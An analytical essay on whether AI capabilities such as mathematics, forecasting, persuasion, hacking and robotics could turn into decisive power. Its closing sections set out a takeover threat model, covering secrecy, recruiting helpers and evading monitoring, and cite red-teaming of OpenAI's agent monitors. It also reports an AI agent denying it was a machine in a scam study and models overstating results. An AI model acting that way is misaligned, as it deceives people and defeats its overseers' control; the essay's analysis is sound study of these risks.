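An AI model doesn't have to breathe, keep warm or stay upright, so none of its computation goes to running a body. Data centres need cooling, but separate machines handle that. This is probably only a small advantage over humans. By Jerison's formula, running a human body takes about 190 g of a 1,350 g brain, even on the assumption that leaves the least tissue for thought. Freeing all of it would leave only 16% more tissue for thinking. On the same assumption, an elephant would have about four times as much.

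Speed and copying are much larger advantages, and both can be bought. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI introduced a mode that runs its model GPT-5.6 Sol at 14 times the normal speed. But faster models and extra copies need chips and electricity, so whoever owns the computers decides how fast the models run and how many copies there are.

Lacking a body also limits a model's control over the world. A chimpanzee can pick up a stick, but a model can only produce output for software, a person or a robot to act on. That person, or the owner of the software or robot, can usually refuse.

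### What more computation buys

Developers train a language model by making it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave the correct word a probability p, the loss for that word is −ln p, so a model that gives the right word a 25% chance has a loss of about 1.39. Averaged over a lot of text, the loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computation:

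loss = L + a × (computation)^(−α),

where L is the part that no amount of computation removes, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α is small. If it is 0.05, for example, ten times as much computation cuts the removable part of the loss by 11%, and halving it takes a million times as much.

Better methods can lower the loss without more computation. In November 2026 OpenAI published data on how the perplexity of its base models (e raised to the power of the loss) had changed over time. The evaluation group METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The formula above would suggest a slowdown, so something besides larger computers is probably responsible.

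We can learn little from the loss curve about how much cognitive ability a whale gains from extra brain tissue. Parameters are more like synapses than neurons. If 1,000 artificial neurons each connect to another 1,000, the 2,000 neurons have a million parameters between them, and doubling the neurons quadruples the parameters. Two models with equal numbers of parameters can also differ greatly in ability if one has trained on more text. The curve doesn't measure practical power, either.

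### Where a task is nearly all thinking

Mathematics requires almost nothing but thought, and a computer can check a model's work. Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones. A model can therefore fail and correct itself thousands of times using few resources.

In June 2026, Nature reported that the best system in a test, from ETH Zurich, solved six out of ten problems by using other steps to check or improve ChatGPT's answers. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that no fast method for many optimisation problems can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless a much larger class of hard problems is easy too. In November, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent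 Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. GeekRadar reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December, by constructing spaces that can be stretched and bent into a four-dimensional sphere, but not smoothly.

The October results also include many failures. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. It made progress on roughly 9% of them, which is impressive for a first attempt at such problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. These failures did no harm, because a failed proof wastes little more than computing time.

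The Riemann proof also shows how people can rely on work they can't follow. The first Lean version had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, reading the first version without a break would take someone five and a half years, and reading the second would take about nine days. People could trust the first version because a much simpler program had checked it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of oversight, though few tasks outside mathematics have such an exact definition of success.

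### Where it isn't

Research on better ways to train AI is also done on computers, but each idea has to be tested with an experiment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models hadn't seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

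Having no body can't explain this failure. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the human method was presumably among the more successful of many that researchers had tried. But it suggests that a system that can prove theorems can't necessarily decide which experiments are worth running.

AI systems can also control robots. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) describes a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts with 96% success. The same month, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first comes from a specialised system doing a narrow job, but 61% is impressive for a model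 that its developer did not build mainly for robots.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, based on ones that at least one model had already failed. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions, their average fell to 86%. Visual perception was the main weakness, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

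An error rate of a few percent can do this much damage because errors accumulate. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. (The exam starts from known failures, so it probably exaggerates how often models make mistakes in ordinary use.)

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call this problem the "capability-reliability gap" and consider it a major barrier to AI systems that carry out real tasks on their own. They also argue that the easiest tasks to score are the least like professional work. Mathematics with a proof checker would be an extreme case.

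People who expect intelligence to be decisive can reply that AI's progress in mathematics shows how quickly a lead can open. Some sceptics have found this persuasive. One of them, writing in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), had thought language models bad at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but gave up that view after they solved important open problems in mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts this mix of successes and failures, because a machine's strengths needn't come in the same combinations as a person's. On this view, a silly mistake about a picture doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, just as a dolphin would be wrong to judge people unintelligent because they can't communicate by echolocation.

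This seems right as a claim about intelligence, but the mistakes still matter for power. If a plan has ten steps and a system gets each one right 86% of the time, the whole plan works only 22% of the time. If the system can retry each failed step once, success rises to 82%. A system can retry a mathematics problem any number of times, but one trying to take control of something in secret might get no second chance, because a failed attempt could alert the people it needed to fool.

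### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI will far outperform people at few tasks. In many areas, they wrote, most of the remaining error is "irreducible" because events are partly random and people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They proposed forecasting as one of two tests of this view, predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

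The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that come close to this test. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions about politics, business, technology and other subjects. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots so the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's scores since the series began. A score of zero would mean the teams were equally accurate.

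| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, which implies an uncertainty of about six points in either direction, so either side could have been slightly better. The best individual professionals kept a small lead, with four of them outscoring every bot, down from nine in the spring. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, but adding many weaker bots made the forecasts worse. In the summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08. The spring results also hint at the limits of copying, because more forecasters help only if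 the extra ones are good and make different mistakes, and copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The top AI system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those.

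Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update, although controlled experiments show that teams do better. Some models may also have copied the market, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it saw. Dominus (2026) supports this criticism. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark demonstrably beat the price they were given. But those forecasters include the superforecasters' median, so the result is not evidence that people forecast better than AI. Good Judgment also cites the professionals' large lead at Metaculus, but that lead had already almost disappeared by the spring.

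AI bots then took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup on 5 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang developed the winning bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the questions looked only about four months ahead.

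Taken literally, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has caught up with trained forecasters but has not clearly passed them. If they are right that people are near the limit, the bots' scores should now level off around zero. A lasting lead of, say, ten points would show that the limit was only a human one. There is already some reason to doubt that most people are near it, because Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in a 2015 study that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away.

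Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists kinds of question on which AI remains weaker or untested. About a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse than on ordinary questions when asked conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions. Skill at these questions matters more for power than a tournament score, because anyone who plans to change the world needs to know what would happen if they acted. Forecasts decades ahead are harder to test because the results take so long to arrive.

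### A limit that moved

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather, so some forecast error is irreducible, but the practical limit has moved further out. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* reports that, through 6 September of that season, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as good as the center's.

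If errors double every two days, starting measurements about 1.4 times as precise would extend forecasts by a day. Better software also added a day, so earlier forecasters had not used all the information in their measurements. The improvement doesn't remove the limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, which the Hindustan Times puts at about 15 days. The extra day doesn't let anyone control a hurricane, and it gives people power only if they use it, for example to evacuate a town.

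### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They included that condition because participants in many persuasion experiments have nothing to lose. In one experiment that did put money at stake, people could lose a £20 bonus, but it went to charity, and people often give to charity willingly.

AI is now clearly better than humans at persuasion in general. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems persuaded people more reliably, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI raised nearly three times as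 much real money for Save the Children as canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

That donation result has the same weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, so it doesn't refute them. But another finding is a problem for their view that speed is rarely decisive. Experts who had practised against the AI could match it when it had to reply at human speed and length. The AI's advantage came largely from producing more information quickly. Speed evidently matters in conversation and also in forecasting, where *Tetlock Among the Machines* says an AI can do a week of research in half an hour.

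A simulated romance scam comes closer to testing the prediction. El Destape's *El lado oscuro de la IA* describes how researchers from four universities interviewed 145 former scammers and then designed a test with 22 people, who thought they were in a study of online friendship. Each person chatted for a week with an expert human scammer and with an AI agent built on Claude, which denied being a machine when asked. Both then asked the person to download an app. 46% agreed to the AI's request and 18% to the human's. Only one person realised during the week that one of the two chat partners was a machine.

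The headline of Prada (2026), *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*, is too strong for this evidence. The percentages correspond to ten people and four people. Depending on how many people agreed to both requests, chance alone would produce a gap that large 3% to 18% of the time. Nobody lost any money, and people in a study may be more willing than usual to download an app. On the other hand, the model was an early-2025 version of Claude, so newer models might be more persuasive if their safeguards failed. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 responds properly in 97% of simulated scam conversations.

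In a better test, people would lose something if they were persuaded. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) uses such a design with OpenAI's model o3. The experimenters assign each participant a set of values and pay a $1 bonus for choosing the policy that best fits those values. A human or o3 then argues for a different policy, so anyone who is persuaded loses the dollar. A dollar is too little to show what people would do with their savings or their country's secrets, but researchers could use the same design with larger sums.

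In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. He also thinks turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Manipulation matters more to the debate about superintelligence, but the experiment on it was smaller. The prediction about self-interest is therefore still unsettled, though it looks less likely to be right than it did in 2025.

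### What a decisive advantage would take

Even some of the people most worried about superintelligence treat turning ability into dominance as a separate problem. Barnett and Scher (2025), in a report from MIRI, think human extinction is the likely result if superintelligence escapes control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also discusses a US government project that races to build advanced AI. It lists turning the project's lead in capability into a decisive advantage as a separate challenge from keeping the lead, avoiding war and keeping control of the AI.

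A superintelligence acting for itself would need access to important systems, resources, people who help it willingly or because it deceives them, physical means, enough time, and opponents too weak to stop it even with their own AI. These six needs aren't independent, because money can hire people and people can build machines, so a system that met one or two would find the others easier to meet. If it had a 70% chance of meeting each, its chance of meeting all six would be about 12% if they were independent and 70% if meeting one guaranteed the rest.

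The evidence is strongest on access to computer systems. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #190* that a group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days and claimed a $250,000 bounty for it. *AI #192* reports that red teams, who attack systems to test them, got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through weaknesses in other companies' software. These attacks show that skill can lead to access, though people chose the targets. Most of the important hackers so far have been testers of this kind, which is why there has been little damage.

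AI can also make money. One of the developers behind the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events, which amounts to doubling the stake nearly 16 times. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical forecasting bot earns, and a human owned the account. Better forecasts also lose value as others acquire them. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are already buying such tools, and Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon. Growing two million dollars into the resources of a state would take at least about 15 more doublings, and bets that large would move the market price.

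Experiments on persuasion suggest that an AI could recruit helpers. The scam experiment is more relevant than the donation results, because a system with bad goals would probably have to hide those goals. But downloading an app is a small favour, and nobody has shown that AI can keep many people working for months on something that would harm them. An AI might not need to do that if it could divide the work into harmless-looking jobs and pay people for each one.

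AI systems are weakest so far at acting in the physical world. The robot in the Mercedes-Benz trial worked in a factory that people had built, supplied and powered, and the best language model failed 39 of 100 simulated attempts. Robots will probably improve, but a machine that still depended on human factories and power stations would need people's cooperation. In the meantime, an AI system could rely on employees and contractors, as human leaders do.

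A system needs enough time to prepare, and it has to avoid discovery while it does. Greater speed shortens only the parts of preparation that don't involve waiting. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that in three weeks of testing, two researchers found several ways an AI agent could escape OpenAI's internal monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training, when the tests began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models. A rival state's chance to interfere also depends on seeing what is happening. Barnett and Scher point out that training currently requires many thousands of advanced chips, which makes projects visible, but that this could change.

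Human opponents are stronger when they have AI of their own and act together. The forecasting tournaments suggest that, for now, bots have no large advantage over skilled people at predicting events, and those people can also use bots. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that at the start of December 2026, US security agencies and eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers, after recent advances in cryptography. Here the defenders had early warning and acted together. But replacing the old standard in every bank, hospital and power station takes much longer than publishing a new one, and an attacker needs to find only one place that hasn't switched.
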